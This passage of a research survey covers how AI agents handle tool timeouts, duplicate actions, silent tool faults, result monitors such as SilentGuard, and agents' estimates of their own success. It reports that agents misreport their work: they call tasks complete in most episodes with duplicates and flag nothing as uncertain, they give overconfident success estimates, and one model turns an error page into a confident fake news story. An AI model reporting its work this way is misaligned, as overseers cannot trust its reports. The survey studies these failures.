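- *Timeout after dispatch.* The server carries out the request, but the agent stops waiting before the reply arrives.
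- *Delayed visibility.* The change has happened, but the agent reads a copy of the data that has not caught up.
- *Partial success.* A call that should make several changes makes only some of them, and may still return a success code.
- *Stale conflict.* Another process has changed the record since the agent last read it, so the agent's update fails.

A stale conflict, where the record has changed since the agent last read it, is a real failure, but repeating the same request won't help until the agent reads the record again. After a partial success, repeating the whole call can duplicate the part that worked.

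Timeouts are harder to handle, because even a follow-up read may not show what happened. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that "not found" after a timeout can mean the request never ran, is still running, or has finished but isn't visible yet. Retrying completes the task in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same result as performing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but charging a card is not. An idempotency key is a unique string that a program sends with a request so that the server can detect a repeat and avoid performing the operation twice.

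According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its interface saves the first response to each idempotency key and returns that response to any repeat, even if it was a server error. If a repeat has the same key but different details, such as a different amount, Stripe rejects it. Keys can expire once they are 24 hours old, after which Stripe treats a repeat as a new request. An agent that resumes an interrupted task two days later may therefore no longer be protected against repeating an action. Version 2 also tries to finish work that failed or stopped partway. PayPal offers a similar key but warns that not all its interfaces support it.

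Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time, rounded to an interval. If the software recalculates the key for each attempt, a retry can get a different key. With one-minute intervals, for example, the server would treat an attempt at 12:00:59 and a retry at 12:01:01 as separate requests. Calculating the key once and storing it avoids this.

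### Checking before retrying

Some servers do not accept keys, so Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also check whether an action has worked before repeating it. They put a wrapper between the model and its tools. It works as follows:

1. Send the action with its key.
2. If the response is a clear success or a clear failure, return it to the agent.
3. If the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout, wait and then run a verifier. This is a read-only check of the action's postcondition, a testable statement of what must be true if the action worked.
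4. If the verifier returns *true*, report success. If it returns *false*, send the action again with the same key. If it returns *unknown*, wait and check again without resending.
5. If the attempts run out, report failure.

The "unknown" answer prevents the wrapper from treating every missing record as proof of failure. But the last step reports failure even if the verifier still returns "unknown." An agent or user who believes the report may then repeat an action that worked. Reporting "outcome unknown" would be more accurate.

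The verifier also has to check enough of the result. Suppose an agent tries to record a $500 invoice, but a partial failure creates the row and leaves the amount blank. If the verifier checks only that the row exists, it returns true and the wrapper reports success. To catch the error, it has to check the full postcondition by comparing the invoice number and amount with the request.

The wrapper can't derive a postcondition from a tool call alone, so a developer has to write one for each kind of action and can easily leave something out. One task in the experiment requires the agent to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues' postcondition for this task covers the account's status and activation time but not the number of messages.

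### Results from 300 runs

In the customer task, the agent creates a record, sets its status to active and sends the message. In the other task, it updates an invoice row, creates a matching record and marks it as recorded. The researchers ran both tasks in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, at three fault levels. At the high level, the probabilities were 35 percent for a timeout after dispatch, 25 percent for delayed visibility, 15 percent for partial success and 10 percent for a conflict.

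Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs, 300 in total. The baseline agent retried after an error without checking.

| Task and fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, baseline | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
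| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

At the high level, the drops in duplicates are too large to plausibly be chance. The two smaller drops on the customer task narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the paper's summary calls the reduction significant in every setting.

At the high level, the wrapper succeeded in every run of the customer task but produced duplicates in 20 percent of them, so its success rate includes runs in which the agent repeated an action.

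An ablation, a test that removes part of a method to see what it contributes, compared three versions on the customer task at the medium level. The baseline succeeded in about 58 percent of runs and produced duplicates in 42 percent. A version that checked but never retried succeeded in 80 percent and produced duplicates in 20 percent, while the full method succeeded in 72 percent and produced duplicates in 28 percent. If each version had 25 runs, as in the main experiment, the eight-point gap between the last two would be only two runs. Checking without retrying therefore did about as well as the full method.

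This makes sense because a timeout in the simulator comes after the server has received the request, so the action has often already worked and retrying fixes little. If many requests had been lost on the way to the server, an agent that never retried would have left those actions undone.

The experiment probably overstates how much the wrapper would help a typical agent, because the researchers instructed the baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The wrapper added both checks and keys, so the main comparison does not separate their effects. The researchers also tested only one small model, on two tasks in a simulator.

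### How often a retry duplicates an action

Checking whether an action took effect before retrying it prevents some duplicates, but not all. If 35 percent of calls time out after taking effect and the server ignores idempotency keys, an agent that successfully retries each of those calls once without checking duplicates 35 percent of all actions.

Now suppose the agent checks for a record before retrying, but 25 percent of read-backs are stale and the agent takes a missing record to mean the action was not done. It repeats an action only if the call times out and the read-back is stale. If these events are independent, the duplicate rate is 0.35 × 0.25, or 8.75 percent.

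These rates are per action, and both tasks in the experiment have three steps. If each step has a 35 percent chance of duplication, the chance of at least one duplicate in a run is 1 − 0.65³, or 73 percent. At 8.75 percent per step, it is 24 percent. At the high fault level, the baseline produced duplicates in 72 percent of runs on one task and 76 percent on the other, while the wrapper produced them in 20 percent on both. The close match may be partly luck, since the simulator had other faults too, but it suggests stale reads could explain most of the wrapper's remaining duplicates.

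To compare other responses to a timeout, suppose that another 5 percent of calls time out without reaching the server. The table shows what happens to 10,000 calls.

| Response to a timeout | Actions done twice | Actions left undone | Outcomes reported as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | 3,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Check, and retry if the record is missing | 875 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait until only 5% of reads are stale, then do the same | 175 | 0 | 0 |
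| Check, and answer "unknown" if the record is missing | 0 | 500 | 1,375 |
| Retry with a key that the server honours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting helps because it gives the data time to catch up, which an immediate second read does not. Answering "unknown" prevents every duplicate but leaves 500 actions undone and gives someone 1,375 cases to investigate. The action had worked in 875 of those cases, or 64 percent, so with these figures a missing record is more likely to be a stale read than a real failure.

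### Requests that are still running

The calculation assumes that a request has either taken effect or never will. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, also tested late commits, where the server carries out a request after the agent has given up on it. The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models on simulated services for billing, email, social media and similar work. A program counted every effect, including duplicates that the agent later reversed.

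The six strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5 percent of episodes when the server had acted but its reply was lost, because they usually checked before retrying. When the action committed late, the rate was 56 percent. It was 74 percent when the network delivered one request twice, a case in which the agent saw an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. The request timed out, so the agent listed the recent posts before posting again. It then listed the posts once more and reported the task complete. The original request went through 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so the announcement appeared twice. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault and asked a human operator, which avoided the duplicate.

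Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem if the delay has no known limit. Suppose an agent always completes the task within ten minutes when the original request never ran. To do so, it must resend the request within those ten minutes. Now suppose the original request is still running and takes effect after an hour. For the first ten minutes, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had never run, so it resends the request and creates a duplicate.

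Waiting works if the service has a short, known limit on how long a request can run. Li used four models to compare waiting against using keys. The percentages are the share of episodes in which every required action happened exactly once.

| Method | Request completes after 90 seconds | Request completes after 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average episode length with the variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
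| Agent's usual behaviour | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Check 1 minute after the request | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Check 5 minutes after the request | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Check 1 hour after the request | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available for every action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

The duplicates that still occurred with keys came from how agents used the keys. In 432 retries after a late commit, the agent reused its original key and created no duplicates. In another 56 retries, the agent had sent the first attempt without a key, and 68 percent of these retries created a duplicate. The agent changed the key in two more retries, and both created duplicates.

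An agent can also choose the wrong key because of how a prompt describes it. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the original key and a second key that offered no protection. Luna retried with the original key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30 trials, Luna used the wrong key in 11 and left the outcome unresolved in 19. The larger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. If the harness stored the original key and attached it to every retry, the model would not have to choose.

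Li also tested a version of the verify-before-retry wrapper. It raised exactly-once success from 59 to 62 percent for the weakest of four models but did not help the two strongest, which already checked before retrying. They may have checked partly because every task asked for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent on the faults that a check could resolve.

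Being able to check whether an action went through can make matters worse if the agent trusts the check too much. Agents duplicated 13 percent of actions that they had no way to read back, compared with 28 to 31 percent of non-idempotent actions that they could read back. Without a read tool, the strongest models asked the human operator in 87 percent of cases. When they had one, they mostly relied on it, even though it couldn't show a request still in progress.

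The agents rarely mentioned the duplicates in their final reports. In 90 percent of the 1,279 episodes with at least one duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80 percent it also listed nothing as uncertain. A later read might have revealed the extra post or charge.

### Reports from deployed software

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) links to bug reports from software for building and running agents. It describes two under the heading "silent no-op", where a tool appears to succeed but changes nothing. In the agent software xagent, the history left out errors caused by badly formatted data, so the model kept repeating the same call. In page-agent, an Alibaba project, an agent made the same click at least four times in a row. In a third report, from the code editor Visual Studio Code, a tool succeeded but returned outdated data.

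In the xagent case, the software removed the evidence of failure before the model could use it. Keeping the error in the history fixes this. Other reports describe the framework LangChain silently dropping a malformed tool call and waiting indefinitely for a reply because it had no default time limit. These reports show that such faults occur in real software, but not how often.

AgentRobustBench tests timeouts but does not yet test silent no-ops or stale data. A model with 3 billion parameters recovered in 47.7 percent of tasks after one timeout and in 14.6 percent when the timeouts recurred on its retries.

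The benchmark gives full credit to an agent that repeats the correct call after a timeout. Retrying is reasonable when looking up a bank balance, but the tasks also include adding a calendar entry, which a retry could duplicate if the first call worked. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent retries safely. In Li's experiment, software that automatically retried timeouts and server errors cut exactly-once success from 72 to 50 percent.

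## Warnings attached to suspicious tool results

Because agents often miss silent faults, some researchers have the harness check for them. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah test each tool result against rules learned from earlier runs and attach a warning to any result that breaks one, but the agent still decides what to do. A later system can also withhold the suspicious value from the agent.

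Both teams used ToolMaze, a benchmark that Zhu, Ma and colleagues introduced in *When Tools Fail* (2026). In each of its 400 tasks, the agent uses a chain of several simulated tools, for example to look up a share price, convert it to euros and send the result. In the simplest of its four levels, no tool has a substitute. In the hardest, several steps have alternative tools or chains of tools. A fault can be explicit or silent, and can affect one call or every call.

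Nine models recovered from silent faults about 37 percentage points less often than from explicit ones, even with a prompt warning that tools might return bad data. On silent faults that affected one call, the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 7 to 43 percent but left MiniMax-M2.7's at about 9 percent. In their ToolMaze experiments, Panthi and Abdelfattah gave this prompt to all agents, so those results show what a warning attached to a suspicious result adds to general advice to be careful.

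### Rules learned from normal runs

The monitor learns its rules from runs without faults. The table shows the main types, with invented examples of results that would break them.

| Rule | Evidence needed to accept it | Result that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Required field | Present in every normal result | A share quote with no currency |
| Repeated value | Matches the request in at least 2 calls, with no exception | A quote for Microsoft when the agent asked for Apple |
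| Positive value | Above zero in at least 3 results, with no exception | A price of −182.50 |
| Allowed category | At least 4 results, with no more than 8 different values | A currency of "UDS" |
| Linear relation | At least 4 results on one straight line, with at least 3 different values | A price of 182.50 dollars and 12,000 cents |
| Date order | Same order in at least 2 results, with no exception | A delivery dated before the order |

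Learning the rules takes under two seconds and needs no language model. Panthi and Abdelfattah split the tasks into five groups and checked each group with rules learned from the other four, so that no rule was tested on the task that produced it.

The monitor accepts rules on little evidence. Three positive numbers are enough to produce a rule that a value must always be positive, which is right for a price but wrong for a bank balance. One rule that fired in the experiments set a linear relationship between a shopping cart's subtotal and its number of items. That may fit a few simulated carts, but in a real shop two cheap items can cost less than one expensive one.

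### A negative price

Suppose an agent has to report a share price in euros, and the quote tool returns a price of −182.50 dollars.

1. The monitor compares the result with the rules for that tool and finds that the price should be positive.
2. It passes the result to the agent unchanged, with a note that the "nominally positive field price_usd is not positive".
3. The note also lists tools that could redo the step. These are the quote tool itself and any substitutes among the tools the agent already has. The monitor finds the substitutes in ToolMaze's public tool data, without access to the task's solution.
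4. The agent can repeat the call, try another tool, or convert the negative price to euros anyway.

In the main experiment, the monitor issued 484 warnings. The agent next called a listed substitute in 49 percent of cases, a different tool in 34 percent and the same tool in 14 percent. In the other 4 percent, it made no more tool calls.

### How much the warnings helped

On ToolMaze's two hardest levels, the detector flagged 79.6 percent of silent faults and 1.39 percent of correct results. These rates are per tool result, and a run contains many results, so the chance of a false warning is higher for a whole run. In a separate test without faults, 14 of 114 runs (12 percent) had at least one false warning.

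Four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families then attempted 80 hard tasks, each with a silent fault. They completed 90 of 320 runs (28.1 percent) with the monitor and 35 (10.9 percent) without it. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, completed 20 of 80 runs with the monitor and 5 without it. The gain was about as large when the two DeepSeek models could reason at length, so longer reasoning did not make the warning unnecessary.

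Even with the monitor, 72 percent of the runs failed. The detector misses only about a fifth of these faults, so many agents must have failed after a warning. Some would have failed even without a fault, since the two DeepSeek models completed only 65 percent of similar fault-free tasks.

Panthi and Abdelfattah also corrupted order lookups in 50 retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Warnings raised completion by 14.0 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 12.0 for V4 Pro. Flash's whole gain came from runs with impossible order statuses, where it completed 20 of 50 with warnings and 6 without. When the amounts in an order did not add up, it completed 35 of 50 runs with or without warnings.

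On 32 AppWorld tasks held back for a final test, Flash completed 25 both with and without the monitor, although the monitor gave a warning in every faulty run where it was used. Flash had little room to improve because most of these faults did not stop it from finishing. The researchers chose tau-bench and AppWorld faults that the rules could catch, so these two tests measure how useful a warning is rather than how well the detector finds unfamiliar faults.

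### Removing the list of tools

Panthi and Abdelfattah ran the two DeepSeek models on 57 hard tasks under three conditions to find out which part of the warning helped. In two of the conditions, every tool result came with the same message: "This result may be unreliable; verify it before relying on it." One of those two also listed the tools that could redo the step.

| Attached to every tool result | V4 Flash completed | V4 Pro completed | Total of 114 |
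|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Warning | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Warning and list of tools | 19 | 24 | 43 |

The warning without the list did no better than no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. In another test, where both versions included the list, agents completed 40 of 114 runs when the warning named the broken rule and 43 when it gave only the general message. An experiment of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, so naming the rule might still help a little.

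The agents had substitute tools, but none of the 270 tool descriptions listed other tools that could do the same job. An agent that distrusted a share price therefore had to work out for itself where else to get the price before it could correct any error and complete the task.

The experiment does not show that noticing errors is unimportant. The warning accompanied every result, correct or not, so it contained no evidence about which result was wrong, but the agents may have spotted the bad value themselves and then used the list to replace it. A more direct test would remove the list from warnings that appear only when a rule is broken, but Panthi and Abdelfattah did not run one. Also, most of the benefit came from V4 Pro.

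### Faults based on real incidents

A detector may do well on a benchmark because its rules happen to suit the benchmark's faults. For a harder test, Panthi and Abdelfattah used incidents from a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu (2026) recorded these incidents in *When Errors Become Narratives* and sorted 22 silent failures from eight weeks into five classes.

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
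|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaves differently from the development machine | 1 | A missing system command makes every tool appear unavailable |
| The code relies on a false assumption | 4 | A model omits one line, and every later field moves up a place |
| An error disappears or loses its explanation | 5 | An exhausted quota reaches the operator as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| A model turns an error into a plausible story | 4 | An error page becomes industry news |
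| Someone skips a setup step, or a diagnostic tool is blocked | 8 | A new job never runs because nobody added it to the schedule |

An invalid character in scraped text cut a request short, and the server returned an error. A logging mistake saved the error text where the day's findings belonged. A model that was supposed to find themes in the findings then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as industry news. Sending log messages to a separate output stopped error text from being saved as findings.

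People reading the system's output caught about 70 percent of the failures. That figure comes from one system with an attentive operator, and it leaves out every problem that automated tests caught early. Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the automated checks in place at the time would not have fully caught any of them. Checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of them from happening again. Learned rules have a similar limitation, because they describe only what earlier results looked like.

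An author who had not seen the monitor's rules based eight types of fault on Wu's classes. The monitor flagged 46 percent of these faults in V4 Flash's runs and 45 percent in V4 Pro's. In Flash's runs, it caught 8 of 10 faults that moved values into the wrong fields, 3 of 10 error pages presented as content, 1 of 9 swapped reference numbers and none of 8 truncated results.

The agents completed about two thirds of the tasks with or without the warnings. In runs without warnings where the researchers could trace the corrupted value, it reached a later tool call or the final answer about one time in five. Most of the runs where it spread still counted as successful, so the completion rate does not reflect all the damage the faults did.

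### Errors that satisfy every rule

Suppose the quote tool returns last week's price of $182.50 when the current price is $130. The result has all its fields, names the right company, and gives a positive price in "USD". The price in cents is exactly 100 times the price in dollars. The result passes every rule, so the agent gets no warning. A table missing half its rows can also pass if each remaining row looks normal, and the monitor in RetryRealistic failed to catch missing rows.

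Rules like these can only find errors that make a result look abnormal. To detect the old price, the monitor would need other evidence, such as a quote from a second provider.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes SilentGuard, a system that gathers such evidence by sending extra queries to the same service. It mainly targets services that ignore part of a request. In the paper's tests, 10 of 15 public research databases ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. For one search, the chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

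Suppose a catalogue has 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. An agent asks how many tumour samples passed, but the service ignores the quality filter and returns 120. Nothing about that number looks wrong. SilentGuard then asks how many tumour samples did *not* pass and how many there are in total. On a service that applies its filters correctly,

N(tumour and passed) + N(tumour and not passed) = N(tumour)

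where N is the count the service returns. Here the service answers 120 to all three queries, and 120 + 120 is not 120, so the check fails.

This check can miss errors too. If a search for "batch_1" also matches "batch_10", the service adds the extra records to one count and removes them from the other, so the sum is still correct. The check can also fail on a correct result if some records have no quality status or the database changes between queries.

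### When SilentGuard withholds a result

SilentGuard treats checks like this one as exact and estimates their false-alarm rate as zero. It also uses learned rules like those in *Outcome Monitors*. For a rule that held in n normal results, it estimates the false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2). The estimate is therefore 20 percent for a rule supported by three results and 1 percent for a rule supported by 98.

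When a result fails a check, SilentGuard repeats the call once. If the new result also fails, SilentGuard withholds the value when the check's estimated false-alarm rate is at most 1 percent, and otherwise shows it with a warning. No learned rule in the ToolMaze runs had more than 52 supporting results, which was too few to meet the 1 percent limit, so SilentGuard withheld values only after exact checks. The experiments therefore don't show whether the false-alarm estimates can separate reliable learned rules from unreliable ones.

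After withholding a count, the harness accepts only a count that has passed the check. It rejects any other number the agent submits, up to twice, and then returns the answer that the count cannot be determined.

### Advice compared with enforcement

Dip and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 36 counting tasks with six types of persistent silent fault. The last column shows accuracy on the same tasks without faults.

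| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warned after a failed exact check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warned and named recovery tools | 37.2% | 9.8% | 52.9% | 82.5% |
| Warned and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |
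| Recounted automatically by another route | 3.0% | 57.3% | 39.7% | 83.3% |

The warning alone changed little, although the agents noticed it. With an earlier version of the warning, their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 on tasks without faults, but they still reported the suspect count in 64 percent of the runs with a warning. Allowing the agents to leave the question unanswered helped a lot on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59 percent across models.

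Naming recovery tools nearly halved the wrong answers but did not increase the number of correct ones, as it had in ToolMaze. One likely reason is that ToolMaze's list often pointed to a different tool that worked, whereas these agents were mostly querying the same faulty catalogue. According to the automatic recount, a route to the right answer often existed, but the agents rarely found it.

Enforcement also depends on good evidence. When the harness blocked counts that a language model judged suspicious, 70.8 percent of answers were still wrong. That fell to 6.1 percent when the model could see the results of the extra queries. With *Outcome Monitors*, 72.2 percent were wrong, but its learned rules fired in only 3.5 percent of the faulty runs, so this result is weak evidence of how useful its advice is.

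SilentGuard avoids nearly all wrong answers by giving almost no answers when a fault is present. This is useful when a wrong count would go into a scientific paper, but it leaves the user without a count. The automatic recount looks better in the table because it handled the faults it was designed to handle. On six new types of fault, it returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tests and marked 49 of them as verified. SilentGuard returned 53 wrong counts, all from faults that its check could not detect.

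Agents recovered much more often when the harness showed them what to change. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one misnamed filter for nine real databases. SilentGuard rejected the unknown name before sending the request and returned the list of valid ones, which turned a silent fault into an explicit one. Correct answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 percent. On the five databases where the right filter was on the list, agents answered 80 to 100 percent of questions correctly. On the other four, where they had to write the filter into a search string themselves, they got 26 to 63 percent right.

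Stronger models do not respond to warnings reliably either. A warning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89 to 11 percent. But GPT-5.6 Terra's fell only from 62 to 54 percent, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59 to 63 percent. The warning also lowered the three models' average accuracy on tasks without faults from 92 to 72 percent, whereas SilentGuard raised it to 98 percent.

### The cost of false alarms

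Whether a harness should withhold a flagged result depends on how often its alarms are correct. Suppose that 1 in 100 tool results is wrong and that the monitor in *Outcome Monitors* performs as it did on the hard ToolMaze tasks. Out of 10,000 results, it would flag about 80 wrong ones and 138 correct ones. Withholding them all would remove more correct results than wrong ones, which is a strong reason for a harness with learned rules to attach warnings instead of withholding results.

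Warnings can also do harm. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's 114 runs without faults, five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it, so the average effect was zero, but the data are also compatible with a loss of about 5 points. With that loss, and a gain on faulty runs at the low end of its range (about 11 points), the monitor would help overall only if at least 32 percent of runs contained a fault. Faults are probably much rarer than that in ordinary use, so the case for the monitor depends on its warnings doing almost no harm in runs without faults.

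Exact checks can also raise false alarms. One of the six faults in Dip and colleagues' counting test made the service ignore the word "not". This broke SilentGuard's extra query but usually left the original count correct. Agents without a guard gave wrong answers in only 6 percent of these runs, so SilentGuard probably withheld many correct counts. That would explain most of the fall in correct answers from 16.4 to 2.4 percent.

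When a silent fault affected only the first call to a tool, a simpler method did better than SilentGuard. Sending every call twice and keeping the second result led to 60 percent completion on ToolMaze, compared with 48 percent for SilentGuard. But it also repeated an average of 2.4 bookings, payments, messages or similar actions per run. Repeating only the calls that read data would avoid those duplicates, though Dip and colleagues did not test that version.

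## How well agents estimate their own chance of success

A harness can check individual tool results, as the monitors in the previous section do. It can also prompt the agent to estimate the probability that a whole piece of work is correct, so that a person can review the doubtful pieces and accept the rest. This estimate is more useful for deciding what to review than a claim of completion, but only if it is related to how often the work succeeds.

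### Estimates before, during and after a repair

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected agents' estimates of their own chance of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a problem or add a feature in an existing software project. The tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across four files, and tests determine whether the agent's patch (its set of changes) works.

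A separate agent estimated the patch-writing agent's chance of success. Both were built on the same model, so they had the same abilities but saw different things. The estimating agent could read files and search the project's history, but it could not run code. It saw the task and the untouched project before the work began, the record so far at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the steps, and the task and the finished patch afterwards.

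The table shows the average estimates in percent. The estimates GPT and Claude made before starting the work were calculated from the published gaps between estimate and result.

| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 27 |

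All the average estimates were too high except Claude's at the 75 percent mark. Across models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70 percent or higher, while only 11 percent of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30 percent.

Models' overconfidence can't come mainly from favouring their own work. When GPT and Gemini rated their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks, every combination was overconfident. Both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

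### Calibration error and ranking

The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort the estimates into bands, find the gap between the average estimate and the actual success rate in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more estimates:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average estimate in band b − success rate in band b|

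Here n_b is the number of estimates in band b and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open geometry conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After they removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, the model settled 9 of the remaining 87.

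| Stated chance | Problems | Average estimate | Solved | Gap | Gap × share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

Apart from rounding, the last column adds up to an ECE of 0.513, which is also the difference between the average estimate (61.7 percent) and the overall success rate (10.3 percent). The ECE equals this difference whenever the estimates in every band err in the same direction.

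Despite this huge error, the estimates contain useful information, because the share of solved problems mostly rises with the stated chance. The AUROC, which depends only on how the estimates rank the problems, was 0.71. Dividing every estimate by six would bring the average into line with the results and cut the error within these groups to about 0.06. It would leave the order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. (One can only pick the number six after seeing the results.)

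The agents' estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study were poor on both measures. For estimates made after the work, the ECE was 0.42 for GPT, 0.66 for Gemini and 0.37 for Claude, and the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58. The study also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Answering "50 percent" every time scores 0.25, and every method tried before or after the work scored worse than that for every model.

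Better ranking can come with more overconfidence. Using the higher of the "before" and "after" estimates gave the best ranking of any method for GPT and Claude, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.65, but also the greatest overconfidence.

### Why seeing the patch did not help

For all three models, the AUROC of the success estimates was slightly lower when the agent had seen the finished patch than when it had seen only the task, although one would expect the patch to help. It fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini.

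None of these differences is statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that the patch brought no detectable improvement. GPT's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so neither estimate is clearly better than guessing. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three models moved in the same direction, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

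Their explanation is anchoring, in which a plausible patch draws the agent's attention away from what could go wrong. In one task, the agent had to add a new dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the estimating agent gave a 45 percent chance of success. It said the biggest risk was getting the exact name of a setting right without an outside reference. The setting was in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on. The patch ultimately failed, but another agent that had seen it gave an 82 percent chance of success. That agent listed what the patch added and concluded that the "logic seems sound".

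A patch with the wrong name for the setting would look just as tidy as one with the right name, so by Bayes' rule, tidiness should have done little to reduce doubt about the name. If the project's files did not contain the right name, a reviewer that could only read those files had no way to confirm it. Kaddour and colleagues do not report whether a wrong name caused the failure, and one example can't show how often anchoring occurs.

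Another possible explanation is that a model can predict little beyond the task's difficulty, which is already visible at the start. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its chance of success at every step of simulated household tasks, and rewarded estimates that matched the eventual outcome. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

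Hathidara's method separates the two abilities by comparing several attempts at each task, while Kaddour and colleagues compare different tasks, which mixes the two. Failure may also be unusually hard to predict in this kind of work. On a related coding benchmark, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports only a small gain from estimating confidence from past experience, which it attributes to how hard it is to predict whether a patch will fail.

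A model's stated estimate may also leave out some of what the model represents internally. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted the success of three small open models better from their internal activations than from the probabilities of their output text.

### Doubt that does not identify failures

Confidence fell during 71 percent of GPT's runs and 97 percent of Claude's. It fell in successful runs as well as failed ones, and the average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other. A harness that used falling confidence to stop failing runs early would therefore have stopped many successful ones too.

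Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in the runs that succeeded and by 38 in those that failed. Its AUROC dropped from 0.62 at the first checkpoint to 0.52 at the last. Gemini is a partial exception to the general pattern because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it had only 22 successes.

The falling estimates improved calibration. At the 75 percent mark, GPT's ECE was 0.19, its lowest with any prompt. Its average estimate had moved closer to the true success rate as it fell, but its estimates barely distinguished the tasks it completed from those it failed (AUROC 0.53). Claude's average estimate fell past the true rate to 10 points below it.

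Claude's average estimate was 17 percent when the estimating agent could see three quarters of the work, but went back up to 61 percent when it saw only the finished patch. Part of the difference may be that an unfinished run contains errors and incomplete work that a patch doesn't show.

### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

Kaddour and colleagues also changed the instructions for reviewing a finished patch. The ordinary prompt asked the agent to review the patch and estimate the chance that it was correct. The other prompt told the agent to look for problems, such as unusual inputs that the patch would mishandle, before giving an estimate.

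In one task for Open Library, an online book catalogue, the patch added a new identifier to the list of fields that the software fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 percent chance of success because the change was small and matched how the software handled other identifiers. The bug-finding reviewer followed the code further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the reply, and gave the patch a 25 percent chance. The patch failed. The ordinary reviewer could have found the same evidence in the project's files but had not looked.

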